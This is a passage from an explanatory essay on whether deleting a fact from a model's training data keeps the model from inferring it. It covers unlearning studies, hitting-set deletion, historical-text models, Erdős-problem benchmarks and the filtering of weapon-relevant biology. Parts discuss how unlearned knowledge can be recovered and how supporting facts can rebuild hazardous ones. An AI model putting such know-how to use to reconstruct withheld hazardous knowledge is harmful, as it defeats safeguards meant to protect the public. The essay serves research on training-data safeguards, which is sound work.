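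| Feng and colleagues | 7 to 9 billion | Kept layers fixed and transplanted changes in weights |
| Liu and colleagues | 6 and 8 billion | Replaced activations with ones from a run with added noise |

None of these studies looked for an excluded fact in a full-scale commercial model, and several of the methods would be hard to use on one. Isolating an added direction or transplanting a change in weights requires a copy of the model from just before it learned the fact. Researchers have such a copy when they finetune a model on a few thousand documents. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge number of documents at once, and the developer may not know which of them supported the inference.

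Reading activations is more practical, because a developer has access to its own model and knows which fact it is looking for. The developer could train a classifier to read birth years from the activations for other people's names, then apply it to Mira's. If the classifier gave 1989 more often than clues such as her career stage would explain, that would be evidence that the model had inferred the year during training. If the classifier failed, the developer would learn much less, because the model might represent the year in an unreadable form, as Gemma did with Tokyo.

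If a model works out the year only when asked, there may be nothing to find in its activations when it reads Mira's name. The developer would have to ask a question that prompts the inference and look for the Rivna bridge in the activations while the model answers. This requires knowing that the bridge is the link, and for most excluded facts nobody has a list of every possible link. These methods could therefore help refute premise (4), but a search that finds nothing would do little to establish it.

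## Deriving an excluded fact through written reasoning

Premise (5), that the model cannot derive the excluded fact through written reasoning, is harder to defend than premise (4). The main obstacle for the small models in the previous section was that a single forward pass could identify the bridge entity too late to look up the second fact. Writing removes this obstacle. After a model writes "the Rivna bridge", the next forward pass starts with the name in its context window and can use all of its layers to look up the second fact.

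Asked for Mira's year of birth, such a model might write three sentences. The first, "Mira turned 30 in the year the Rivna bridge opened", repeats the magazine profile. The second, "The Rivna bridge opened in 2019", repeats the transport article, which the model can now recall because it has just written the bridge's name. The third subtracts 30 from 2019. Each step only requires the model to recall one stated fact or subtract one visible number from another. This is why the models that Balesni and colleagues tested could combine two invented facts in writing but not without writing out the steps.

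Writing doesn't help a model that cannot recall the supporting facts. If it misremembers the opening year, it will confidently derive the wrong birth year. It also has to think of the bridge, which a question about a birth year doesn't hint at. But a model that writes can list whatever it remembers about Mira and reason from each item in turn, and a user can ask it to try again. Writing probably helps less when the evidence is spread over thousands of documents, since a model is unlikely to recall 1,500 coin flips one by one and count them.

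### Information supplied when someone uses the model

An exclusion proof covers only the training records, not documents that a user uploads, pages that a search engine returns or the output of any other tool. If the model cannot recall when the Rivna bridge opened, it can look up the date.

A developer can restrict these sources, for example by blocking certain searches, but such a rule governs how people use the model and needs its own evidence. To tell whether a model derived a fact from its weights, an observer needs both a complete record of the context window and a proof about the training data.

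### Theorems and contingent facts

Suppose a developer deletes every statement that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 from a model's training data. Anyone who understands multiplication can still find the two factors without observing the world, given enough time or a computer. The same is true of every theorem, because theorems follow from axioms and definitions, which any corpus that teaches mathematics contains.

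Mira's birth year is a contingent fact, meaning it could have been different. A reader can infer it from the profile and the transport article, but if the developer deletes both, along with all other evidence, even the cleverest reader can only guess. Similarly, to know a measurement's result, someone has to make the measurement or infer the result from other measurements.

Exclusion is therefore least effective for theorems. A theorem is true in every situation consistent with the data, so premise (3) is false for it no matter what the developer deletes. Deleting the known proof keeps the model from reciting it, but the model can still derive the theorem if it finds a proof itself, which can be as hard as working out a private encryption key from the public key.

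Much scientific knowledge is partly contingent and partly derivable. The boiling point of a new compound is a contingent fact, but general laws and data about similar compounds may narrow it to a small range. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) states its main finding in its title. One likely reason is that an experiment's outcome depends partly on facts nobody has observed yet, so good reasoning isn't always enough to predict it.

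### Newly solved mathematics as a test

New proofs are an unusually clear test of whether a model derived a result. If nobody had written a proof before a model produced it, the proof cannot have been in the training data, even if the developer kept poor records of that data. A checked proof also rules out luck, because a model that guesses whether a conjecture is true will be right about half the time, but it won't guess several pages of valid argument.

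In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) built such a test from questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of these problems, chose 68 conjectures from those still open in August 2026, looking for the hardest and most interesting. Models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had no internet access, but they could use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

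A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

One of Astra's two solutions concerns the primes that divide at least one of the sums of pairs from a set of *n* different positive integers. For 1, 2 and 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that the number of these primes grows at least as fast as log *n*, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra's strongest result is that it grows at least as fast as √*n*.

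Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and other set-ups, at a total cost of over $220,000. Including these, Astra solved five conjectures:

| Problem | Subject | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Infinite networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
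| 126 | Primes that divide sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside networks with many links | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given smaller one | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

People and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

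The test's weakness is that "open" means only that the experts consulted know of no solution. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had found existing papers that solved them, which he hadn't known about. An overlooked solution is less likely for the 68 problems, because specialists have given most of them a great deal of attention. Epoch AI's list of solutions mentions none that turned up in older work, though the list isn't meant as a history of each problem.

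The variety of Astra's answers is further evidence against recitation. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct arguments among its four proofs of problem 126 and three among its six disproofs of problem 74. A model repeating one memorised text would probably give the same argument each time.

The ideas may not have been new. Adamczewski and Bloom describe contamination as a spectrum, from copying a published solution to recombining known techniques in a way that counts as real research. They say it can take experts a long time to place a given proof on it. Recombination is a problem for a developer who wants to exclude a theorem, because a model might derive the theorem from known techniques that remain in its training data.

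The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, tests something even closer to an excluded fact. Its mathematicians set problems they had solved but whose proofs they had never published or posted online. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and expert referees passed at least one answer on seven of them.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

It is much harder to establish where a contingent finding came from, as a dispute in September 2026 illustrates. Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an uncharacterised system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked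 for 21 hours, and one found a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking version of the enzyme. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that earlier research had identified the enzyme, so the claimed discovery is the pattern next to its gene.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had studied the same system for four years without publishing. He told The Irish Times (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that the group had shared key findings with Claude while using it to code and draft manuscripts. He was concerned that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV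 reports no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

The resemblance between the two findings can't show whether Claude inferred the pattern or had been told about it. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of reporting by The New York Times, Mestre's group had analysed the same data from a 2022 experiment that Claude is supposed to have found for itself. Two competent analyses of the same data should reach similar conclusions, so we would expect a match either way.

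If Anthropic could prove that no training record contained Mestre's drafts, this exclusion proof would answer his main concern. It would not show what the agents had in their context windows, and The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's scientists did not describe their precise prompts. Another test would be to give the same prompts and databases to a model from a company whose models Mestre's group had never used. If that model also found the pattern, Claude would not have needed the group's drafts to find it.

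Even on Anthropic's account, Claude derived the pattern using evidence in the database that its agents searched, not from its weights alone. Excluding every trace of this system from the training data would not have prevented the discovery, because the DNA sequences came through a tool.

### Models trained only on old text

A more controlled approach is to train a model only on text from before some date and test whether it can reach later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

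Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date is no substitute for excluding that information from its training data. *ExAnte* (2025) found that, under most of the prompting methods tried, Gemini Pro relied on later knowledge in about 90% of its answers to one set of questions. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical research, therefore uses only studies that first appeared after June 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff that developers had published for its models. The researchers dated each study by its earliest appearance and dropped 95 candidates because an earlier preprint existed.

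Researchers have trained several language models entirely on historical text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913.

Keeping later text out proved difficult. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents containing anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The 13-billion-weight model can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later text can get in through modern introductions to old books and modern documents with wrong dates. Levine and colleagues also found that the newest software for transcribing scanned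 pages tends to insert modern facts. They call such models free of contamination by construction, but they have not yet fully achieved this.

Excluded facts can also enter a model through finetuning. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) applies its cutoff date to both the pretraining data and the examples that teach a model to follow instructions. Levine and colleagues took their first instruction examples from old etiquette manuals and cookbooks, but then used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and converse with it, which they acknowledge affected its behaviour. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting every answer in their training examples to words from a passage written before 1913 and a short list of common words such as "the".

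They then asked TypewriterLM about historical events. The better of their two finetuned versions gave the right year and some correct detail for 6.2% of 576 events before the cutoff and 0.1% of 1,168 events after it. That 0.1% is a single event, but the model also recalled few of the events before the cutoff. If it recalled leaked events at the same rate, one recalled event would suggest that about 16 had leaked. The true number could be higher, since leaked events probably appear in fewer documents.

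Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date journals. The catalogue date can be the year a series began, so later volumes of an old journal passed the filter. Premise (2) therefore failed despite the project's considerable efforts to prevent this.

Contingent events are good for detecting leaks because a model can't infer them. Nothing printed before 1931 implies that Roosevelt would sign particular laws, so a model that lists them must have read about them. A correct answer about relativity, by contrast, is hard to interpret because either a leak or a successful derivation would produce it. The check in the forecasting study mentioned above flags an answer as leaked only if it names something released after the cutoff that the model couldn't have invented independently. It would miss a leak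 if the model had read the later paper but repeated its result without such a name.

Levine and colleagues propose testing their models on later inventions and discoveries, such as the helicopter and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but report no results. Luo and colleagues did not attempt it. The model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a model with 3.29 billion weights, describes further training on physics texts as a step towards a stage called "discovery RL". The model's makers trained a separate base model for this purpose because the training data for their standard one included some text from after 1900.

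The closest evidence so far comes from a programming test. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of Python, a language first released in 1991, and gave them 100 tries at each new problem. The models solved some, but every correct answer was a one-line program or a small change to an example. In one case, the model changed a plus sign to a minus sign to turn a function that encodes messages into one that decodes them. Performance improves slowly with model size.

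If TypewriterLM failed to rediscover relativity, that would be weak evidence about what a strong reasoner could derive from the physics of 1911, because the model still struggles with school science. It scores 27.9% on a set of harder school science questions, where guessing among four options would give about 25%.

### Assessing premise (5)

For Mira's birth year, premise (5) is false for any model that can recall both supporting facts and connects them. A user who suspects the link can prompt the connection by asking which bridge opened in the year Mira turned 30. If no evidence about her age remains, the model can't derive the year, but premise (3) already protects the fact. Premise (5) adds protection only when the evidence remains but the derivation is too hard, or the model's recall too unreliable, for the model to complete it. The same applies after unlearning, because a model may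 rebuild a deleted fact from facts it retains.

Whether a fact is too hard to derive depends on the model and the budget. Three of Astra's five solutions cost more than $300, so a developer testing with a $300 limit would have missed them. Astra proved problems 548 and 571 in one attempt out of three. If that was its real success rate, a single test would miss the ability two times in three, and a developer would need eight tests to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Someone who only wants to know a fact doesn't need a formal proof, so a test that requires one will also miss some ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that became 1.2 million lines of Lean.

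That people have failed to derive a result is also poor evidence that a model can't derive it. Problem 548 had been open since 1962, yet Adamczewski and Bloom describe Astra's proof as surprisingly short.

In all these tests, somebody gave the model a precise question, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. A model is therefore less likely to derive an excluded fact that no user knows to ask about than these success rates suggest. This gives developers little protection for hazardous knowledge, because a person who wants to make something dangerous usually knows what to ask for.

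Unlike an immediate answer, written reasoning can show the developer which supporting facts the model used, provided the written steps reflect how it reached its answer. When a model derives Mira's birth year in writing, for example, the steps include the clue from the profile and the year the bridge opened.

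## How much must be removed to block the inference

Once a developer knows which supporting facts lead to Mira's birth year, it can delete those facts too and train a new model. If it deletes enough of them, the remaining data no longer determine the year, and premise (3) becomes true.

The developer could delete just enough supporting facts to break every derivation of the excluded fact. This removes little useful data, but the developer has to know what the derivations are. Deleting everything on the topic avoids that requirement but removes far more data.

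### Choosing which supporting facts to delete

Let F be the excluded fact that Mira was born in 1989, and suppose the remaining data contain five relevant facts:

- *a*: Mira turned 30 in the year the Rivna bridge opened.
- *b*: A transport article says the bridge opened in 2019.
- *c*: A minister's biography says he gave a speech at the bridge's opening in 2019.
- *d*: Mira was born three years before her brother Tomas.
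- *e*: Tomas was born in 1992.

F can be inferred from any one of three sets of facts: {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *c*} and {*d*, *e*}. A set no longer implies F if any of its facts is missing, so the developer has to delete at least one fact from every set. Deleting *a* and either *d* or *e* does this. Deleting *b*, *c* and *d* also works but takes three facts. Deleting a single fact can't work, because no fact is in all three sets.

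A set that contains at least one fact from every route is a hitting set, and finding the smallest one is the minimum hitting set problem. Removing the smallest set may not preserve the most useful information. Few people would miss *a* or *d*, but many might want to know when a bridge opened. A developer can therefore give each fact a weight based on how useful it is and look for the hitting set with the lowest total weight.

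Deleting {*a*, *d*} blocks F only if nobody can infer the deleted facts from the remaining data. Suppose the data also state that Mira and the engineer Jonas Pell turned 30 in the same year (*g*), and that Pell turned 30 in the year the Rivna bridge opened (*h*). Together, *g* and *h* imply *a*, so {*g*, *h*, *b*} and {*g*, *h*, *c*} are also routes to F. The developer now has to delete at least three facts, such as {*a*, *d*, *g*} or {*b*, *c*, *d*}.

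Wu and colleagues, whose rules for family relationships appeared earlier in the definition of deductive closure, handle this with a program that finds every way to derive the target in one step and deletes one premise from each. The program then treats each deleted premise as a new target and repeats the process. Finally, it restores any deleted fact whose return would not make the target derivable. The result contains no unnecessary deletions, though a smaller set may exist. The program makes its choices at random, and over many runs it found between 6 and 17 different sets for more than half of the facts in their data.

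The minimum hitting set problem is NP-hard in general, so finding the smallest set can be impractical in large cases. Just 50 candidate facts give about 10^15 possible sets to delete. But a developer doesn't need the smallest set. It can keep deleting whichever fact appears in the most unbroken routes, which is quick and eventually breaks every route on its list. In the original example, this deletes *a* and then either *d* or *e*. In other cases, it may delete a few more facts than necessary and so lose some useful data.

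Unknown routes are a greater difficulty because F can still be inferred through them. If the developer has never heard of Tomas, its list of routes contains only {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}. Deleting *a* alone blocks both, but F still follows from *d* and *e*. More computing won't reveal the missing route, because nothing on the list points to Tomas.

Some hidden values also have no small hitting set. Suppose any 78 flips count as enough evidence to tell whether the coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. If the data contain 1,500 flips, the developer has to delete at least 1,423 to leave no more than 77. Selective deletion works best when the evidence consists of a few distinctive facts.

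### Measurements from unlearning

Most of the evidence on how much must be removed comes from research on unlearning in trained models. In 2024, Wu and colleagues introduced the term "deep unlearning" for removing a fact and enough supporting facts that the remaining facts no longer imply it.

The researchers finetuned four models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. They then used four unlearning methods to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time. There can be more than one set of facts whose removal would block the inference of a relationship, so they scored each method on the set it came closest to removing in full. They measured how much of that set the method removed and how many of the other facts the model kept.

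No method removed at least 80% of a sufficient set while keeping at least 80% of the other facts. The best result came from training Llama 2 7B to make the target statement less probable. Once this had removed at least 80% of a sufficient set, the model had lost 23% of the other facts on average. Removing 80% may still not block the inference, because every deletion in these sets is necessary. If blocking a relationship takes ten deletions and the method makes only eight, the relationship still follows from the remaining facts.

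Blocking the inference of one family relationship could take more than ten deletions, because the same relationship follows from facts about parents, children, spouses and siblings. Many real facts have fewer connections, so this number may overstate how many deletions are usually needed.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning on real facts. They used YAGO3-10, a database of more than a million relations drawn largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and picked 200 facts that Llama 3 8B already knew and 200 that Qwen 2.5 7B knew. After making each model unlearn its facts, they asked it about related facts, following chains of up to three links. They gave the facts the model still affirmed to OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model, which rated from 0 to 5 how confidently it could infer the unlearned fact from them.

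In most tests, measured forgetting was at least 20% lower when the evaluation included supporting facts than when it asked only about the target. On Qwen, for example, one unlearning method scored 0.70 for the target alone and 0.53 with supporting facts included, where 1 means complete forgetting. The unlearning method left about 85% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged. Facts the model held with low confidence also helped the judge infer the target.

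In one case, unlearning greatly reduced a model's confidence that B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But the model still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the deleted fact from these two claims. This is a reasonable guess but not a proof, because an architect can be known for its work with a company without having designed all its buildings.

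Since o4-mini did the inferring, the results show what a capable reader could infer from the unlearned models' answers, not that those models could recover the facts themselves. This is closer to premise (3) than to premise (4). For 50 of the targets, the judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. When the two disagreed, the students had often missed routes among 50 to 100 facts, or the judge had overlooked an inference that took several steps. Both kinds of error suggest that a developer could easily miss a route.

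### Cutting routes in larger models

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested selective removal on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. They used two other language models to extract 4,122 relations from the seven Harry Potter novels. Of the relations each tested model had learned, they chose the 100 with the most supporting routes as targets. One such relation is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from their having the same parents.

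To find routes, they asked the model for facts about a character, followed these to other characters, and continued until a chain reached the second character in the target relation. Another model checked whether the facts in each chain supported the target. Because every route was a chain of links between two characters, they could replace the hitting set problem with the minimum cut problem, which is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal separates two points in a network. Computers can solve this quickly even for large networks. But the method would not suit the unnamed city, because three distances that jointly identify a place don't form a chain.

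The cuts required removing 136 of the 516 supporting facts the search found for Qwen and 132 of the 539 it found for Gemma, in addition to the 100 targets. The table gives the results for one of the five unlearning methods. A route scores 1 if, after unlearning, the model gives a wrong answer to a question about at least one of the route's facts. Otherwise, the score is the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the route's weakest fact.

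| Facts removed | Qwen: average route score | Qwen: neighbouring answers unchanged | Gemma: average route score | Gemma: neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 95% | 0.387 | 93% |
| Targets and the cut | 0.883 | 89% | 0.583 | 84% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 61% | 0.999 | 20% |

The cut weakened the routes considerably and did much less damage than removing every supporting fact. The route score can mislead by itself, though, because a model too damaged to answer questions will appear to have forgotten everything. When two other methods removed all the supporting facts from Gemma, the route score was a perfect 1, but every neighbouring answer changed and the model scored zero on a reasoning test.

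Some of the improvement also came from extra training. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen 236 training examples about the targets alone, the same number as with the cut, its score rose from 0.555 to 0.716. This rise accounts for about half of the gain in the table.

The experiment also gives a rare measure of how many routes a search can miss. The search found 2,618 valid routes in Qwen and 1,376 in Gemma, whereas the relations extracted from the novels gave 3,197 and 2,794. For 7 of Gemma's 100 targets, the search found no route, although the extracted relations contained at least one for each. The search also read characters' names from the model's internal activations when its answers left them out, which raised the number of valid routes found in Gemma from 828 to 1,376.

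Cutting also became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average route score across the five methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have found a smaller share of the routes for the added targets. They could compare their search with seven books, but nobody has a complete set of relations for checking a search about a real-world fact.

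The scores in these three studies measure whether the supporting facts are still available. None of the studies reports how often an unlearned model derives the target.

### What carries over to text a model never trained on

The number of supporting facts a developer has to remove depends on the facts and the rules that connect them, and is the same whether the developer removes them from a trained model or from the data before training. The finding that blocking the inference of a single fact in a trained model can require more than ten deletions therefore also applies to filtering training data, where it is also hard to find every way the fact can be inferred.

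Unlearning one fact can disturb others because it changes weights that many facts share. In the table, removing only the targets changed 5% to 7% of the neighbouring answers. Leaving a sentence out of the training data doesn't do this kind of damage, because the model misses only what it would have learned from that sentence.

Unlearning may also suppress a fact without erasing it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared models that had never trained on medical text with models that had unlearned it. They finetuned both kinds on medical text until the models predicted it as well as an ordinary model. At 1.8 billion weights, the unlearned model needed one-thirteenth as many tokens as the most thoroughly filtered one, apparently because most of the medical knowledge was still in its weights.

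Unlearning treats a supporting fact as a single item, but the same fact may appear in thousands of documents in a pretraining corpus. Premise (2) would have to hold for every wording of every supporting fact on the list. Deleting whole documents would also remove the unrelated facts they contain.

A developer could combine the two approaches by searching for routes in an older model trained on unfiltered data, then deleting the supporting facts before training a new one. No published experiment appears to have done this and tested whether the new model can still infer the target.

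### Removing a whole topic

A developer who can't list the routes to an inference can delete the whole topic and expect most of the supporting facts to go with it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could help someone develop a weapon. The stronger of their two filters removed every document that contained two or more technical terms from a list they compiled. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

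O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on questions about related but less dangerous biology. When the models had to score each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. Filtering worked less well on multiple-choice questions. Inference could explain some of the difference, but clever guessing is a simpler explanation. In the original set of questions, someone who always picked the longest answer would be right 46% of the time. The researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, but subtler clues may have remained.

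In another test, which is more informative about inference, they finetuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous biology, which could not have taught them the missing facts. Some models had trained on the facts before their developers scrambled their internal processing of the topic. These models quickly recovered their knowledge, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. If the filtered models had inferred the missing facts during pretraining but been unable to state them, the finetuning might have enabled them to state some.

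Rathi and Radford filtered medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, while trying to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting individual tokens. To delete tokens, they used a small classifier to mark the medical ones, then replaced those with a placeholder. They could therefore remove a medical phrase from an article about farming and keep the rest.

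The paper measures the effect of filtering by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. At the largest model size, it would need less than 1/7,000 as much computing to match a model trained with token deletion, and about 1/30 as much to match one trained with document deletion. The filtered models with 1.8 billion weights scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one of these models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token deletion also slightly lowered scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

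The slowdown increased with model size for both kinds of deletion. If larger models had been better than smaller ones at inferring the missing material, the slowdown should have shrunk. This is the best evidence so far that removing a topic can keep models from learning it even as they get larger, at least within this range of sizes.

The filtering results are much weaker evidence that models can't infer excluded facts. Both filters removed supporting facts along with direct statements, so there may have been little left to infer from. Much of medicine and biology also consists of facts that are hard to infer from other facts, such as drug names and the results of particular experiments. To test inference separately, researchers would have to remove only the direct statements and compare the result with a model trained without the direct statements or the supporting facts.

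In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million parameters on filtered versions of Wikipedia. One version left out only the biology articles, and the other also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then finetuned the models on biology. The model that had trained on the neighbouring topics caught up with an unfiltered model after 85 million tokens, while the other took 92 million. The neighbouring topics may therefore have given it a small head start. But medical articles also state many biological facts outright, so the head start needn't have come from inference.

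Model size also limits these results. Models with up to 8 billion weights usually failed to combine two obscure facts without writing out the steps, so we would not expect models with 1.8 or 6.9 billion to reconstruct much of a science that was removed from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size, so they can't show how the effect changes with scale. They also tested short answers from models that had not learned to hold a conversation, so we can't judge from their results what a strong model could derive through written reasoning.

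Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. They also note that some text improves a model's medical ability without containing medical knowledge, and a classifier for medical content would not remove it.

A filtered model can also use facts given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about published biology papers, and their filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the paper's abstract.

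### What a stronger exclusion proof would have to state

Besides certifying that no training record matches the excluded text, a stronger exclusion proof would cover a list of supporting facts, *S*. If *D* is the committed training data, it would certify that

**for every fact *s* in *S*, there is no record *d* in *D* such that match(*d*, *s*) is true.**

The developer would also publish a list of routes, *R*, and show that each one contains at least one fact from *S*. Anyone with both lists could check this quickly. *R* would have to include routes that restore deleted facts, such as {*g*, *h*, *b*}. In the first version of the Mira example, *S* could be {*a*, *d*} and *R* would be the three original routes.

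The proof would still not show that *R* is complete. Its completeness would depend on how well the developer had searched, and Wang and colleagues' results on Gemma show how much a search can miss. The developer would also need to repeat the search whenever it added documents, because one new fact can complete a route. A more ambitious proof might certify that the excluded fact cannot be deduced from the data, but no program can reliably compute everything that can be deduced from ordinary text.

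With a test for exact wording, each addition to *S* requires only a few more searches. A test that recognises any wording already takes a lot of work, and a longer list would add to it. Publishing the lists could also be dangerous. If F is a step in making a weapon, *R* contains several ways to work it out. The developer could keep the lists secret and prove the statement in zero knowledge, but then someone trustworthy would have to examine them.

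For a whole topic, the developer could instead certify that no record scores above a fixed threshold on a published classifier. This requires no list of routes, but its reliability depends on the classifier's accuracy. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. If a corpus contained a million hazardous documents, that filter would miss 20,000 of them and delete about 1.25 million harmless ones.

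A lower threshold would miss fewer documents and delete more harmless ones. Rathi and Radford tried deleting from 3% to 50% of all tokens. Deleting more made the models worse at medicine, but also at everything else.

Deleting tokens instead of whole documents loses less data, and a developer could delete selected supporting facts this way. Removing *a* would then mean deleting one sentence of the magazine profile instead of the whole profile. The proof would have to cover the edited text. Rathi and Radford also tested a version in which the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. Those tokens remain in the training records, so a developer who used this version could not certify their absence. The model might also learn from reading them, and Rathi and Radford cite earlier work on out-of-context reasoning for this risk.

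How much useful data a developer must remove for a stronger proof depends mostly on what else the supporting facts are good for. Blocking the inference of Mira's birth year requires removing two sentences that few people would miss. Blocking the 100 Harry Potter relations removed about as many additional facts as 3% of all the relations extracted from the novels. If a hazardous procedure follows from standard laboratory protocols, the supporting facts are ones that every biology student needs. When a developer wants to block many such procedures, the shortest list of facts to remove will tend to contain those that appear in the most routes, and these are likely to be the general facts that matter most to a model's usefulness.
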